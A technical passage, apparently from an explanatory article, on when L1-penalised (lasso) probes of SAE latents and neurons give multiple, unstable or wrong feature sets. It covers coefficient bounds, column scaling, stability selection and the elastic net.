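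*The Geometry of Uniqueness, Sparsity and Clustering in Penalized Estimation* (Schneider and Tardivel, 2020) states the condition geometrically. The vectors with all entries between −1 and 1 form a cube with one dimension per feature. Fixing k entries at 1 or −1 gives a face of codimension k, which has k fewer dimensions than the cube. Some y has several solutions exactly when the row space meets a face whose codimension is larger than rank(X). With one text and two features, the cube is a square and the row space is a line through its centre. For X = (1, 1), the line passes through a corner, which has codimension 2, and the rank is 1, so some y has several solutions. For X = (1, 2), the line leaves the square through an edge, at (½, 1). An edge has codimension 1, which is not larger than the rank, so every y has one solution. λ doesn't affect this, because it only changes the size of the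 cube.

*The Geometry of Sparse Analysis Regularization* (2019) notes that studying multiple solutions can seem rather formal, since there is usually only one. Schneider and Tardivel prove that the set of matrices violating their condition has zero volume, but they warn that the condition can still fail in practice. For example, if every entry of X is 1 or −1 and features outnumber texts, some y always has several solutions, because any row of X is a corner of the cube. The same reasoning applies when a researcher records only whether each SAE latent fired, as 1 or 0. If a single text activates more latents than there are texts in the dataset, some label has several solutions, though it may not be the label the researcher cares about.

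When the columns have just one linear dependence, the condition reduces to a test on its weights. Some label has several solutions if and only if the weights can be made to sum to zero by choosing a plus or minus sign for each. For x₁ + x₂ = x₃ + x₄, the weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which already sum to zero. Some label also has several solutions when one column is the average of two others (½, ½ and −1), but no label does when it is their sum (1, 1 and −1), because no choice of signs makes those weights sum to zero. With thousands of arbitrary weights, the test becomes very hard. *The Geometry and Well-Posedness of Sparse Regularized Linear Regression* (Everink, Dong and Andersen, 2024) uses the case of a single dependence to show that verifying such conditions is co-NP-hard for various sparsity penalties, so nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly for every large matrix. The paper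 also proves that, with squared error, if the solution is unique for every y, it changes continuously with y. For most probing work the rank check is enough, since the researcher has one particular label in mind.

### Features that no label can select

The matrix X = (1, 2) represents one text, on which feature 1 has activation 1 and feature 2 has activation 2. With equal penalties, the lasso never selects feature 1, whatever the label, because feature 2 can produce the same prediction with half the coefficient and so half the penalty. The KKT conditions require |2r| ≤ λ, where r is the residual, so the inner product of feature 1 with the residual is at most λ/2 in absolute value, but selection requires it to be λ.

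Schneider and Ewald call the features that can appear in a solution for at least one y the structural set. This set depends only on X and the relative penalties, so part of the selection is fixed before y is observed. They therefore argue that the lasso is not a purely data-driven selection procedure. In this example the structural set is {2}, so a lasso fit on both features gives the same results as one on feature 2 alone.

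Now let the penalty be 1 per unit of the first coefficient and 2 per unit of the second. Both features reach their limits at the same residual, and for y > 1 the solutions are

(y − 1 − 2c, c) for every c from 0 to (y − 1)/2.

At y = 3, for instance, (2, 0), (1, ½) and (0, 1) are all optimal. Labels below −1 also give several solutions, with the signs reversed, and labels between −1 and 1 give zero coefficients. If y is drawn from a standard normal distribution, there are several solutions about 32% of the time. Doubling the penalty on a coefficient has the same effect on selection as halving its column, so using the unequal penalties amounts to fitting an ordinary lasso on (1, 1).

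Schneider and Tardivel give a test for whether the lasso can produce a given pattern of signs, written as a vector σ of 1s, −1s and 0s. Some y produces the pattern if and only if no coefficient vector gives the same predictions as σ with a smaller L1 norm. The French latents can never have positive coefficients on latents 1 and 2 together with a negative one on latent 3, because x₁ + x₂ − x₃ equals x₄, and using x₄ alone gives an L1 norm of 1 instead of 3. The test implies that a single feature is outside the structural set exactly when its column is a weighted sum of other columns and the absolute values of the weights add up to less than 1. In Schneider and Ewald's matrix with identical columns, (1, 0) is ½ of (2, 1) minus ⅙ of (0, 3), and the absolute values of the weights add up to ⅔.

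Scaling all columns to the same length brings every feature into the structural set. If the columns have length 1, any weighted sum of them whose absolute weights total less than 1 has length less than 1, so it can't equal any column. The selected sets can still be small when the structural set is large. For X = [1 1 0; 0 1 1], the solution is always unique and has at most two features, yet each of the three features is selected for some label.

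### Exact zeros and the scale of the columns

Neither paper discusses SAEs, so this example is an application of their results. Suppose two latents fire on the same single text in a dataset, with activations of 1 and 2. Apart from rows of zeros, their columns form the matrix (1, 2). If the columns are not rescaled, the lasso never selects the latent with the smaller activation, whatever the label. Standardising the columns, by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, makes them identical, as does dividing each by its maximum. Any solution that selects one of the latents is then not unique.

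The preference for the larger latent provides no information about French and little about the language model. Doubling a latent's encoder weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its decoder direction then keeps the SAE's reconstruction the same. Regression on raw columns therefore gives a unique answer that depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Standardising the columns removes this dependence, but the answer is then no longer unique.

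Such pairs may be common. If 16,000 latents each fired independently on one text in 1,000, about 5,900 would fire exactly once in a sample of 1,000 texts, or roughly six per text. Real latents vary widely in how often they fire, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The ties are unlikely to affect the strongest features in a selected set. With standardised columns, a balanced 0/1 label and an intercept-only fit, a latent that fires once has an inner product of about 16 with the residual, compared with 500 for a latent that matches the label perfectly. Latents that fire once can be selected only when λ is small, and a filter on mean activation like that of Kantamneni and colleagues would remove most of them first.

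Exact zeros do not create ties by themselves. A second solution needs a dependence b among the columns in E with Σᵢ sᵢbᵢ = 0. Multiply one column in the dependence by 1.01, and its weight in b shrinks by about 1% while the others stay the same, so the sum is no longer zero. If the columns' scales can take any positive value, as the scales of SAE latents can, an exact tie has probability zero no matter how many entries are zero. This extends the case for uniqueness to raw SAE latents, which the argument from smooth activations did not cover. In the French example, raising latent 1's activations by 1% makes {1, 2} the only solution, and lowering them by 1% makes {3, 4} the only one. (That such a small change can replace the whole selected set is a separate problem.)

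Standardising removes this protection because it fixes the scale of every column. The four French latents all fire on two texts, so they have the same standard deviation and remain tied. Rescaling each column to a maximum of 1 can create further ties. Suppose three latents fire on the same two texts and have rescaled columns (1, 0.2), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.8). The middle column is the average of the other two. For the graded label (2, 0.5) and λ = 1, a coefficient of 1 on the middle latent therefore gives the same fit and the same penalty as ½ on each of the others.

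Even when the solution is unique, scaling affects which features the lasso selects. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, study this for binary features. Let q be the share of examples on which a feature equals 1, so that its variance is q(1 − q). Suppose the features are uncorrelated, there is no noise and β is the true coefficient. After centring, if the researcher divides each column by (q(1 − q))^δ, the lasso selects the feature whenever

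|β| n (q(1 − q))^(1−δ) > λ.

The table gives the value of λ below which each of two features enters the model when n = 1,000. Both features have a true coefficient of 1, but one is active on half of the examples and the other on 1%.

| Scaling | Active on 50% | Active on 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (δ = 0) | 250 | 9.9 | 25 |
| Standard deviation (δ = ½) | 500 | 99.5 | 5 |
| Variance (δ = 1) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

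Standardising reduces the disadvantage of rare features but does not remove it. Dividing by the variance removes it but makes the coefficients noisier. Larsson and Wallin acknowledge that features are almost never uncorrelated in practice, and report that the effect also appears in experiments with a much wider range of designs. Most SAE latents are rare by construction, so a lasso on raw or standardised activations will tend to select a common latent over a rare one with the same true coefficient. Centring also turns every zero into a nonzero number, so the researcher loses the sparse matrix that makes very wide tables manageable.

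Larsson and Wallin also fitted the lasso twice to each of four real datasets, once with standardised columns and once with each column divided by its largest absolute value, and chose λ by cross-validation each time. On the triazines dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardisation all had zero coefficients after the other scaling. Published pipelines for SAE latents use both scalings.

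## Coefficient bounds as a test of which features every solution needs

The activation matrix X, the labels y and the penalty λ determine the full set of lasso solutions, but a solver returns only one. Running it again with the columns in another order may not find a second. Tibshirani's more systematic check computes the smallest and largest coefficients that each feature takes across all solutions. If this range excludes zero, every solution selects the feature.

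### Two linear programs per feature

The method has three steps.

1. Fit the lasso once with any solver, and compute the residual r = y − Xβ̂.
2. Find the equicorrelation set E, the features with |Xᵢᵀr| = λ, and their signs sᵢ.
3. For each feature i in E, find the minimum and the maximum of xᵢ over all vectors x that satisfy X_E x = X_E β̂_E and sⱼxⱼ ≥ 0 for every j in E.

The first step can use any solution, because all solutions share the same residual and therefore the same E and signs. The constraints in the third step describe the polytope of solutions. Minimising or maximising one coordinate over a polytope is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. Tibshirani writes the equation with a projection matrix. Pantazis, Lagani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso*, use the simpler form given here and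 count 2|E| linear programs, where |E| is the number of features in E.

For the four French latents, the equation requires a prediction of ½ on each French text:

x₁ + x₃ = ½, x₁ + x₄ = ½, x₂ + x₃ = ½, x₂ + x₄ = ½.

When all four coefficients are nonnegative, the range for each latent's coefficient is [0, ½].

Each end of a range is the feature's coefficient in some solution, and because the polytope is convex, every value in between also occurs. Zero can be an end of a range but is never strictly inside it, because no two solutions give a feature opposite signs. Tibshirani calls a feature in E indispensable if its range excludes zero and dispensable otherwise. All four French latents are dispensable. Pantazis and colleagues prefer "replaceable" because "dispensable" may mislead. If two features are perfect copies of each other and also the strongest predictors, both are dispensable, yet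 removing both would damage the fit.

The solution is unique exactly when every coefficient's range is a single point. This test is correct even for the exceptional labels where the rank check wrongly suggests multiple solutions. In the earlier example with orthogonal columns a and b, c = (a + b)/2, λ = ½ and y = 1.5a + 0.5b, the columns in E are dependent, but the linear programs return the single values 1, 0 and 0 for the coefficients of a, b and c.

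In the second step, the result can be wrong if the researcher takes E to be the features that the solver happened to select, because the programs then can't find any solution that uses other features. Coordinate descent returns {1, 2} on the French data, and with E = {1, 2} both latents would wrongly appear indispensable. Pantazis and colleagues avoid this by starting from the solution with the largest selected set, which they compute with Tibshirani's version of LARS or with an elastic net whose squared penalty approaches zero.

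### Tibshirani's example

Tibshirani applies the method to his ten-column example, in which X₄ = (X₂ + X₃)/2, y = −X₁ + X₂ + X₃ and λ = 1. He drew the entries of X₁, X₂ and X₃ from a standard normal distribution and made the last six columns orthogonal to the first four so that they would not affect the solutions. E contains the first four features, with signs −, +, + and +.

| Feature | Lower bound | LARS solution | Upper bound | Status |
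|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8928 | −0.8928 | −0.8928 | indispensable |
| 2 | 0.2455 | 0.6201 | 0.8687 | indispensable |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3746 | 0.6232 | dispensable |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4973 | 1.2465 | dispensable |

The bounds can be checked by hand because the columns in E have only one dependence. Reducing the weight on feature 4 by t adds t/2 to the weights on each of features 2 and 3. Starting from the LARS solution, the weight on feature 4 reaches zero at t = 0.4973, which gives (−0.8928, 0.8687, 0.6232, 0). In the other direction, the weight on feature 3 reaches zero first, at (−0.8928, 0.2455, 0, 1.2465). The solutions form the segment between these two points.

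The coefficient of feature 1 has a single value because the feature's column is not a weighted sum of the others in E, so no dependence among the columns can change it. Any such feature is indispensable for almost every y.

Feature 2 is indispensable even though X₂ = 2X₄ − X₃. Using this equation to remove feature 2 from the solution at the first end of the segment would preserve the predictions, but it would change the coefficient of feature 3 to −0.2455 and that of feature 4 to 1.7374, raising the L1 norm from about 2.38 to 2.88. A feature is replaceable only if other features can take its place without increasing the L1 norm, and here the norm increases once the coefficient of feature 2 drops below 0.2455.

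Features 3 and 4 are each dispensable, but no solution leaves out both. Tibshirani confirms this by minimising the coefficient of feature 4 subject to x₃ = 0 and finding that the minimum is positive. A group of any size can be tested by minimising the sum of sᵢxᵢ over the group. Every term is nonnegative, so the minimum is zero exactly when some solution omits the whole group. For the French latents, the minimum of x₁ + x₂ is 0 and the minimum of x₁ + x₃ is ½. A researcher can therefore drop the two genre latents together, but not the speech latent and the European latent, because no remaining latent fires on the European speech.

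The bounds do not show which features generated the label. Since X₂ + X₃ = 2X₄, the label also equals −X₁ + 2X₄, and the coefficients in both formulas have an L1 norm of 3. If Tibshirani had computed y from features 1 and 4, he would have obtained the same numbers and the same table. Feature 2 would still be indispensable, although y was computed without it, and feature 4, which was used, would still be dispensable. No lasso solution at λ = 1 selects only features 1 and 4, although they reproduce y exactly.

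The need for feature 2 comes entirely from shrinkage. Because y is an exact combination of the first three columns, the solution without feature 4 changes linearly with λ, at least up to λ = 2.65:

(−1 + 0.1072λ, 1 − 0.1313λ, 1 − 0.3768λ, 0).

Whether a feature is dispensable depends on λ. The smallest possible coefficient of feature 2 is the difference between the second and third entries, 0.2455λ, which is about 0.025 at λ = 0.1 and approaches zero as λ does. This minimum is positive because the penalty shrinks the coefficient of feature 3 faster than that of feature 2, and feature 4 cannot absorb the difference. At about λ = 2.65, the coefficient of feature 3 reaches zero. Just above that value, only features 1 and 2 remain in E, so the solution is unique and excludes features 3 and 4.

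### Logistic probes and other losses

The method requires all solutions to have the same fit, as they do for L1-penalised logistic probes. For these probes, the residual in the second step is the label minus the predicted probability. The third step is still linear, because the probe's weighted sums uᵢ are known by then and only need to be held fixed. In the logistic version of the French example, with λ = ½ and no intercept, every latent's coefficient has the range [0, ln 3].

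An intercept enters the programs as one more variable, with no penalty and no restriction on its sign, and it can create ties. Suppose latent 1 has activation 1 on every French text and 0 elsewhere, while latent 2 has activation 1 on every other text and 0 on French. Without an intercept, each latent controls the prediction for its own texts, and the solution is unique. With an intercept, replacing a coefficient of c on latent 1 with −c on latent 2 and raising the intercept by c leaves both the predictions and the L1 norm unchanged. Any split of c between the two latents, with a matching change in the intercept, does the same. If λ is small enough for the probe to use these latents, each is dispensable, so one researcher could report a latent for French and another a latent for everything except French from the same data.

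Support vector machines, another family of linear classifiers, need different constraints because their loss is not strictly convex and does not guarantee a unique fit. In *FRI*, Pfannschmidt, Göpfert and colleagues (2019) fit an L1-penalised support vector machine, then minimise and maximise the absolute value of each coefficient over all classifiers whose total training error and L1 norm are no higher than those of the fitted one. They call a feature strongly relevant if the minimum is above zero and weakly relevant if only the maximum is. Their software also lets the user fix one feature's coefficient and see how the other ranges change, which shows what features can substitute for each other. They developed it for biomedical data, where a cheap measurement might replace an expensive one.

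### Listing every selected set

Ranges describe one feature at a time, so they do not show which combinations of features can be selected together. Tibshirani points out that listing the faces of the polytope would list every combination, because for almost every y each possible selected set corresponds to one face. In his example, the polytope has two corners, where the selected sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, and an interior, where all four features are selected.

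At a corner, the selected columns are linearly independent. Pruning reaches one corner fairly easily, even in related problems about a network's own weights. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that starts from any optimal set of weights and removes redundant parts until it reaches a corner. It finds one minimal model but does not show how many others exist.

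The number of corners can grow exponentially. Computing all the ranges for forty copies of the French example, each with its own four texts and four latents, would take 320 linear programs. But the polytope would be a 40-dimensional cube, with 2⁴⁰ corners (about 1.1 trillion) and 3⁴⁰ faces (about 1.2 × 10¹⁹). At a million faces per second, listing every selected set would take around 385,000 years. Pantazis and colleagues put the practical limit for listing corners at about 20 dimensions.

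Better algorithms can reduce the work per corner but not the number of corners. According to *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024), listing corners takes exponential time in the worst case, but for simple polytopes, where exactly n sides meet at each corner in n dimensions, the reverse search method takes time proportional to n times the number of corners times the number of sides. A researcher who stops early can't be sure the list is complete. *Forbidden vertices* (2013) cites a proof that deciding whether a partial list omits a corner is NP-hard for unbounded polyhedra, but the proof does not directly cover the lasso's polytope, which is bounded.

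Most questions about a probe do not require a full list. A researcher can use one linear program to check whether a solution can omit a certain group of latents.

### Finding E with an approximate solver

Like the rank check, the second step depends on the tolerance for "equal to λ". A tolerance that is too strict leaves out members of E. For example, with λ = 1, rounding might give French latents 3 and 4 inner products of 0.999999. If the researcher requires a closer match, E will omit both latents, and the programs will report latents 1 and 2 as indispensable.

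A loose tolerance causes the opposite error. If the activations of latent 1 are raised by 1%, {1, 2} becomes the only solution. Latents 3 and 4 then have inner products of about 0.995 with the residual, so a tolerance of 1% includes them in E. The programs now return [0, ½] for latents 2, 3 and 4, and about [0.005, ½] for latent 1, although each coefficient has only one true value. These ranges describe a false segment of solutions, which runs from the true solution to a point that fits equally well but has an L1 norm of 1.005 instead of 1.000.

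Adding the constraint

Σⱼ sⱼxⱼ = ‖β̂‖₁

prevents the second error. With the correct E, the constraint is redundant. With too large an E, it excludes every vector that fits equally well at a higher cost, and the false ranges shrink back to points. The safest procedure is therefore to admit too many features to E and impose the L1 norm explicitly.

Screening rules provide a principled way to do this. They use the duality gap, the difference between the current objective and a lower bound on its minimum that the solver can compute. Let θ be the current residual, scaled so that |Xⱼᵀθ| ≤ 1 for every feature. The rule in *Gap Safe screening rules for sparsity enforcing penalties* (2016), applied to the lasso, guarantees that feature i is outside E whenever

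|Xᵢᵀθ| + ‖Xᵢ‖√(2 · gap)/λ < 1.

The paper proves that, after finitely many steps of a converging solver, exactly the features in E survive this test. Before then, some other features survive too. *Celer* (2018) notes that when the gap is large, the bound is crude and the test eliminates few features. With 1,000 texts, standardised columns and λ = 100, excluding a feature whose inner product is 99% of λ requires a gap below about 0.0005. At 99.9%, the gap must be a hundred times smaller.

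The rule can also prove uniqueness without identifying E exactly. If the remaining columns are linearly independent, so are the columns in E, and the solution is unique. If the remaining columns are dependent, the linear programs can test whether the dependence allows more than one solution.

Some numerical error remains because β̂ is only approximately optimal. Pfannschmidt and colleagues ran into solver inaccuracies in their experiments, so they allow the L1 norm to exceed its recorded value by 0.1%. They also find that features unrelated to the label can have upper bounds above zero, since their model allows some variation in every coefficient. To set a threshold, they randomly permute features to make them useless, at least 50 times by default, and compute the upper bounds of the permuted features.

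### What the ranges leave out

A coefficient's range covers all solutions for one table of activations, one set of labels and one λ. Unlike a confidence interval, it does not reflect how much the coefficients would change with a new sample of texts. When the solution is unique, every range is a single point, however noisy the data are. In Tibshirani's example, feature 1's range has zero width because its coefficient is the same in every solution, which does not mean that its effect has been estimated precisely.

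The ranges also show only exact ties. After the 1% change to French latent 1, the correct ranges are single points close to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which don't show that {3, 4} fits almost as well. Pantazis and colleagues say that exactly equivalent solutions rarely occur in real datasets, and they also compute bounds over solutions whose loss is slightly worse. Their nine datasets come from fields such as bioinformatics and finance, so these datasets don't show how often ties occur among standardised SAE latents, many of which are zero on most texts.

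No published study appears to have computed these bounds for neural activations, although researchers already fit the models they apply to. For example, *A is for Absorption* (2024), a study of how SAE latents divide concepts among themselves, fits an L1-penalised logistic probe, keeps the k latents with the largest weights, and then trains an ordinary probe on those.

Tibshirani's numbers illustrate how a tie could affect this procedure if least squares replaces logistic regression. For k = 2, the procedure selects {1, 2} from the solution without feature 4, because those two features have the largest coefficients in absolute value. From the solution at the other end of the segment, it selects {1, 4} and discards feature 2, which is indispensable but has a coefficient there of only 0.2455. Refitting without the penalty on {1, 4} reproduces the label exactly, but refitting on {1, 2} can't,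 because X₃ is not a combination of X₁ and X₂. Two equally good lasso solutions therefore lead to two-feature probes of different accuracy.

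## When a unique solution is unstable or wrong

In the French example, a 1% change in latent 1's activations determined whether {1, 2} or {3, 4} was the only lasso solution. A fresh sample of texts could easily change the columns by that much. Two such feature sets form a near-tie, meaning that only one is the exact optimum but their fits differ by less than the data can resolve. Tibshirani shows that continuous activations almost never produce exact ties, but his result does not limit how close another feature set can come to the optimum.

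More texts eventually resolve a near-tie, but they don't help when an irrelevant feature overlaps with several relevant ones. The lasso can then return the same wrong set from almost every sample, however large.

### Two neurons that nearly agree

Suppose two neurons have activations x₁ and x₂ on n texts, each with mean zero and variance one, so each column has squared length n. Their correlation is r, and only neuron 1 drives the label:

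y = βx₁ + ε,

where β is positive and ε is independent normal noise with standard deviation σ.

As λ falls from a high value, the first feature to get a nonzero coefficient is the one whose inner product with y is largest in absolute value. The two inner products are

x₁ᵀy = nβ + x₁ᵀε and x₂ᵀy = nrβ + x₂ᵀε.

Neuron 1 leads by n(1 − r)β on average. The noise in this lead is (x₁ − x₂)ᵀε, which has variance σ²‖x₁ − x₂‖² = 2n(1 − r)σ². Dividing the average lead by the standard deviation gives the probability that neuron 2 enters first:

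Φ(−(β/σ)√(n(1 − r)/2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. (This ignores the tiny chance that the noise reverses the sign of both inner products.)

Suppose β/σ = 0.5, so that neuron 1 explains 20% of the variance of y, and the two neurons have correlation r = 0.99. The wrong neuron enters first in about 31% of samples with n = 200 texts and about 6% with n = 2,000, even though the lasso solution is unique in every sample because the two columns are linearly independent. This error rate depends on n and r only through n(1 − r), so reducing it to 1% takes about 4,300 texts when r = 0.99 and about 43,000 when r = 0.999.

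The neuron that enters first also tends to keep the other one out. At n = 200, roughly four in five samples still have only one selected neuron when λ has fallen to half the value at which the first neuron entered. In more than a quarter of those samples, the selected neuron is the wrong one.

The first feature enters a logistic probe in the same way. Just before it enters, a probe with an intercept predicts the same probability for every text, so the feature whose inner product with y minus the mean of y is largest in absolute value enters first.

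### Solutions within a tolerance

A probe that uses only neuron 2 predicts almost as well as one that uses only neuron 1. Its error variance is larger by β²(1 − r²), which is 0.5% of σ², and its root mean squared error (RMSE) is therefore about 0.25% higher. Pantazis and colleagues argue that an analyst should report such alternatives, and they relax the definition of a solution to include them. Given a lasso solution β̂, another coefficient vector β̄ is equivalent if it uses only features that β̂ selects and satisfies

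RMSE(β̄) ≤ (1 + TOL) · RMSE(β̂),

where the analyst sets the tolerance TOL. For logistic probes, the average log loss takes the place of the RMSE. The restriction to features in β̂ is there because many irrelevant features could otherwise join a solution without exceeding the tolerance.

The set of equivalent solutions has a curved boundary, and so infinitely many extreme points. Pantazis and colleagues search a flat-sided region inside it, which they build from the singular value decomposition of X_E. The decomposition gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in coefficient space, each with a singular value dᵢ. Moving the coefficients a distance t along vᵢ moves the vector of predictions a distance dᵢt, so exact ties correspond to directions with dᵢ = 0. The relaxed method also allows movement along directions with small dᵢ, provided that no coefficient changes sign or moves by more than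 l, the largest absolute coefficient in β̂. The algorithm starts with the direction that has the smallest singular value, lists the corners of the resulting region and computes the loss at each. It then adds the direction with the next smallest singular value and repeats these steps until the loss at some corner exceeds the tolerance. Because the loss is convex, every mixture of acceptable corners is also acceptable.

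If d is the largest singular value among the allowed directions, then

RMSE(β̄) ≤ RMSE(β̂) + 2ld√(|E|/n).

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The predictions change by at most d times the distance between the two coefficient vectors. Each of the |E| coefficients moves by at most l, so that distance is at most l√|E|, and the factor of 2 is unnecessary.

For the two neurons with σ = 1, consider a sample in which the lasso gives each a coefficient of 0.25 and the RMSE is about 1. The direction with the small singular value moves weight from one neuron to the other, and the corners are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The bound allows the RMSE to rise by 0.07 at these corners, but it rises by only about 0.0006. The bound is loose because the triangle inequality covers the case where the residual and the change in predictions point the same way. Here they are perpendicular, because both neurons have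 the same inner product with the residual, so the inner product of x₁ − x₂ with the residual is zero.

Pantazis and colleagues split each of their nine datasets in half and searched each half with a tolerance of 1%. They found more than one solution in 16 of the 18 halves, with a maximum of 81. Models built from different solutions performed almost equally well on the other half of the data, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of just under 1%. Solutions from the same half also shared most of their features. One half of the arcene dataset gave 31 solutions with 57 features each, and a typical pair differed by three or four features in all. Some of that overlap comes from the method, which draws every solution's features from the same β̂.

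The differences between halves were much larger. In the industrial dataset secom, the average solution had 45 features in one half and 125 in the other, with λ tuned separately for each. The tolerance captures the alternatives within one fit but misses most of the variation between halves.

Because of the restriction to β̂, the method also cannot recover neuron 1 if the lasso has selected only neuron 2. Pantazis and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing λ through cross-validation, which tends to select too many features. A fixed tolerance also does not adjust for sample size. A gap of 0.25% falls within a 1% tolerance at both n = 200 and n = 2,000, although the right neuron ranks first 94% of the time at n = 2,000.

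### Stability selection

Resampling measures instability more directly. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) run the lasso on many random halves of the data and record the proportion of runs in which it selects each feature. They keep a feature if this proportion reaches a cutoff π between 0.5 and 1 for at least one λ in a chosen range. About 100 half-samples are enough in practice.

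The method comes with a bound on the expected number of false selections:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p),

where V is the number of irrelevant features that survive, p is the number of candidates and q is the average number of features that the lasso selects from a half-sample over the whole range of λ. With 16,000 latents, q = 50 and a cutoff of 0.9, the bound is about 0.2 false latents.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They permuted the values of all but six genes across samples, which destroyed any relation between the permuted genes and the outcome. A lasso tuned by cross-validation still selected 14 permuted genes. When they instead ranked genes by how often the lasso selected them across random subsamples, at least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly from the rest.

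Their bound assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, meaning that each is equally likely to be selected. Activations are unlikely to satisfy the second assumption, because an irrelevant neuron is much more likely to be selected if it tracks a relevant one. *Variable selection with error control* (2011), by Shah and Samworth, draws the half-samples in complementary pairs, so that each text falls in one half or the other, and proves that the original bound then holds even with a single pair. The same paper gives bounds that need neither assumption, as *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) points out. But those bounds only cover features with a low probability of selection. They do not cover an irrelevant feature that the lasso selects from nearly every half-sample, and more resampling will not remove it.

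The effect on the two neurons can be approximated by assuming that the lasso selects only one of them from each half-sample. Let z be neuron 1's lead in the full sample, measured in standard errors. A half-sample has half of this lead on average, and the random choice of texts adds variation of half a standard error, so the lasso selects neuron 1 in about Φ(z) of the half-samples. Neuron 1 reaches a cutoff of 0.9 when z is at least 1.28. At n = 200, z varies between samples with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Stability selection therefore returns neuron 1 in about 22% of samples, neuron 2 in about 4%, and neither in the remaining three quarters. Wrong answers fall from 31% to 4%, mostly because the method usually returns neither neuron.

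A researcher who reads "not stable" as "not relevant" would then discard the neuron that drives the label. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, study this effect, known as vote splitting. They consider an unobserved variable Z that influences y, two noisy copies of Z, and a weaker feature observed directly. They prove that as the sample size n grows and the copies become more accurate, the lasso tends to select one of the two copies, each with equal probability, and then the weaker feature. Each copy is therefore selected in about half of the subsamples, while the weaker feature can be selected in nearly all of them.

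They also simulated datasets of 200 observations with ten noisy copies of Z, each correlated 0.9 with Z, plus ten weaker relevant features and 80 irrelevant ones. Any one of the copies would have predicted y better than any of the weaker or irrelevant features. In the one dataset whose selection proportions they plot, the copies still had lower proportions than many of the weaker features. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, stability selection predicted worse than the plain lasso at most model sizes.

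Faletto and Bien's remedy is to count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a cluster of similar features. For the two neurons this share is 100%, so the pair passes any cutoff. The researcher has to supply or estimate the clusters, and the stable result applies only to the cluster as a whole. Faletto and Bien then combine the cluster's members into a weighted average, with weights that can depend on how often the lasso selected each one. This improves prediction, which is their aim, but doesn't establish which neuron drives the label.

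### The elastic net

The elastic net, which adds a squared penalty of strength λ₂ to the lasso, keeps both neurons. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proposed it partly to select whole groups of highly correlated variables, because the lasso tends to take one variable from such a group and "does not care which one is selected".

Write e for the residual, since r now stands for the correlation. If features i and j both have positive coefficients, the elastic net's optimality conditions are

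xᵢᵀe − λ₂βᵢ = λ and xⱼᵀe − λ₂βⱼ = λ.

Subtracting one from the other gives βᵢ − βⱼ = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀe/λ₂. The residual is never longer than y, so for columns of squared length n and correlation r,

|βᵢ − βⱼ| ≤ ‖y‖√(2n(1 − r))/λ₂.

This is a slightly sharper form of Zou and Hastie's bound. As r approaches 1, the two coefficients become equal. Zou and Hastie proved their version for coefficients with the same sign. Zhou (2013) extended it to coefficients with opposite signs in *On grouping effect of elastic net*.

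The lasso has no such property. When it selects both neurons with positive coefficients, the difference between the coefficients is (x₁ − x₂)ᵀy/(n(1 − r)). In the example with n = 200 and σ = 1, this difference has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ₂ = 200, the denominator becomes n(1 − r) + λ₂, which is 101 times larger, so the mean falls to 0.005 and the standard deviation to 0.010. With the same λ₂ and a λ close to zero, the average coefficients are 0.169 on neuron 1 and 0.164 on neuron 2.

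The elastic net shrinks the noise and the signal by the same factor. The neuron with the larger inner product with y still gets the larger coefficient, so neuron 2 has the larger coefficient in the same 31% of samples in which it would enter the lasso first.

| Method | Neuron 1, n = 200 | Neuron 2, n = 200 | Neuron 1, n = 2,000 | Neuron 2, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso: first to enter | 69% | 31% | 94% | 6% |
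| Stability selection: only neuron to reach 0.9 | 22% | 4% | 62% | 0.2% |
| Elastic net: larger coefficient | 69% | 31% | 94% | 6% |

Zou and Hastie show that the elastic net is equivalent to a lasso on an enlarged dataset. In the notation used here, the enlarged dataset has p extra rows, each an invented text on which a different feature has an activation of √λ₂, every other feature has an activation of zero, and the label is zero. The elastic net's solution is unique because these rows make the columns linearly independent, even when two neurons have identical activations on every real text. In that case the elastic net gives both neurons the same coefficient for any label, whether the network uses one of them, both or neither.

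Stability selection keeps features that pass a cutoff and that the lasso would probably select again from similar data, whereas the elastic net produces coefficients and correlated groups that change little from sample to sample. The elastic net may be enough for a researcher who wants a reliable direction for predicting French, but deciding which of two neurons to study requires more texts, or texts on which the neurons activate differently.

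### A decoy that more texts cannot remove

Let X₁ and X₂ be uncorrelated columns of length one, and let y = X₁ + X₂ with no noise. The third candidate, X₃, is a decoy, like x₃ in the earlier example of a unique but wrong solution. Its correlation with both X₁ and X₂ is 0.6. Its inner product with y is therefore 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while X₁ and X₂ each have an inner product of 1 with y, so the decoy enters first, at λ = 1.2.

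From there down to λ = 0.7 the lasso selects the decoy alone, with a coefficient of 1.2 − λ. Below 0.7 it selects all three columns, with coefficients of

1 − 1.43λ on X₁, 1 − 1.43λ on X₂, and 0.71λ on X₃.

No positive λ gives exactly {1, 2}. If one did, the coefficients on X₁ and X₂ would each be 1 − λ, leaving a residual of λX₁ + λX₂. The decoy's inner product with this residual is 1.2λ, which exceeds the limit of λ for a feature with a zero coefficient.

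As λ approaches zero, all three coefficients approach their true values of 1, 1 and 0, but the selected set still wrongly includes the decoy, X₃. The penalty shrinks the coefficients on X₁ and X₂ below 1, and a small coefficient on X₃ compensates for both with less added penalty than raising them would. *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) gives this explanation for the lasso's failures in general.

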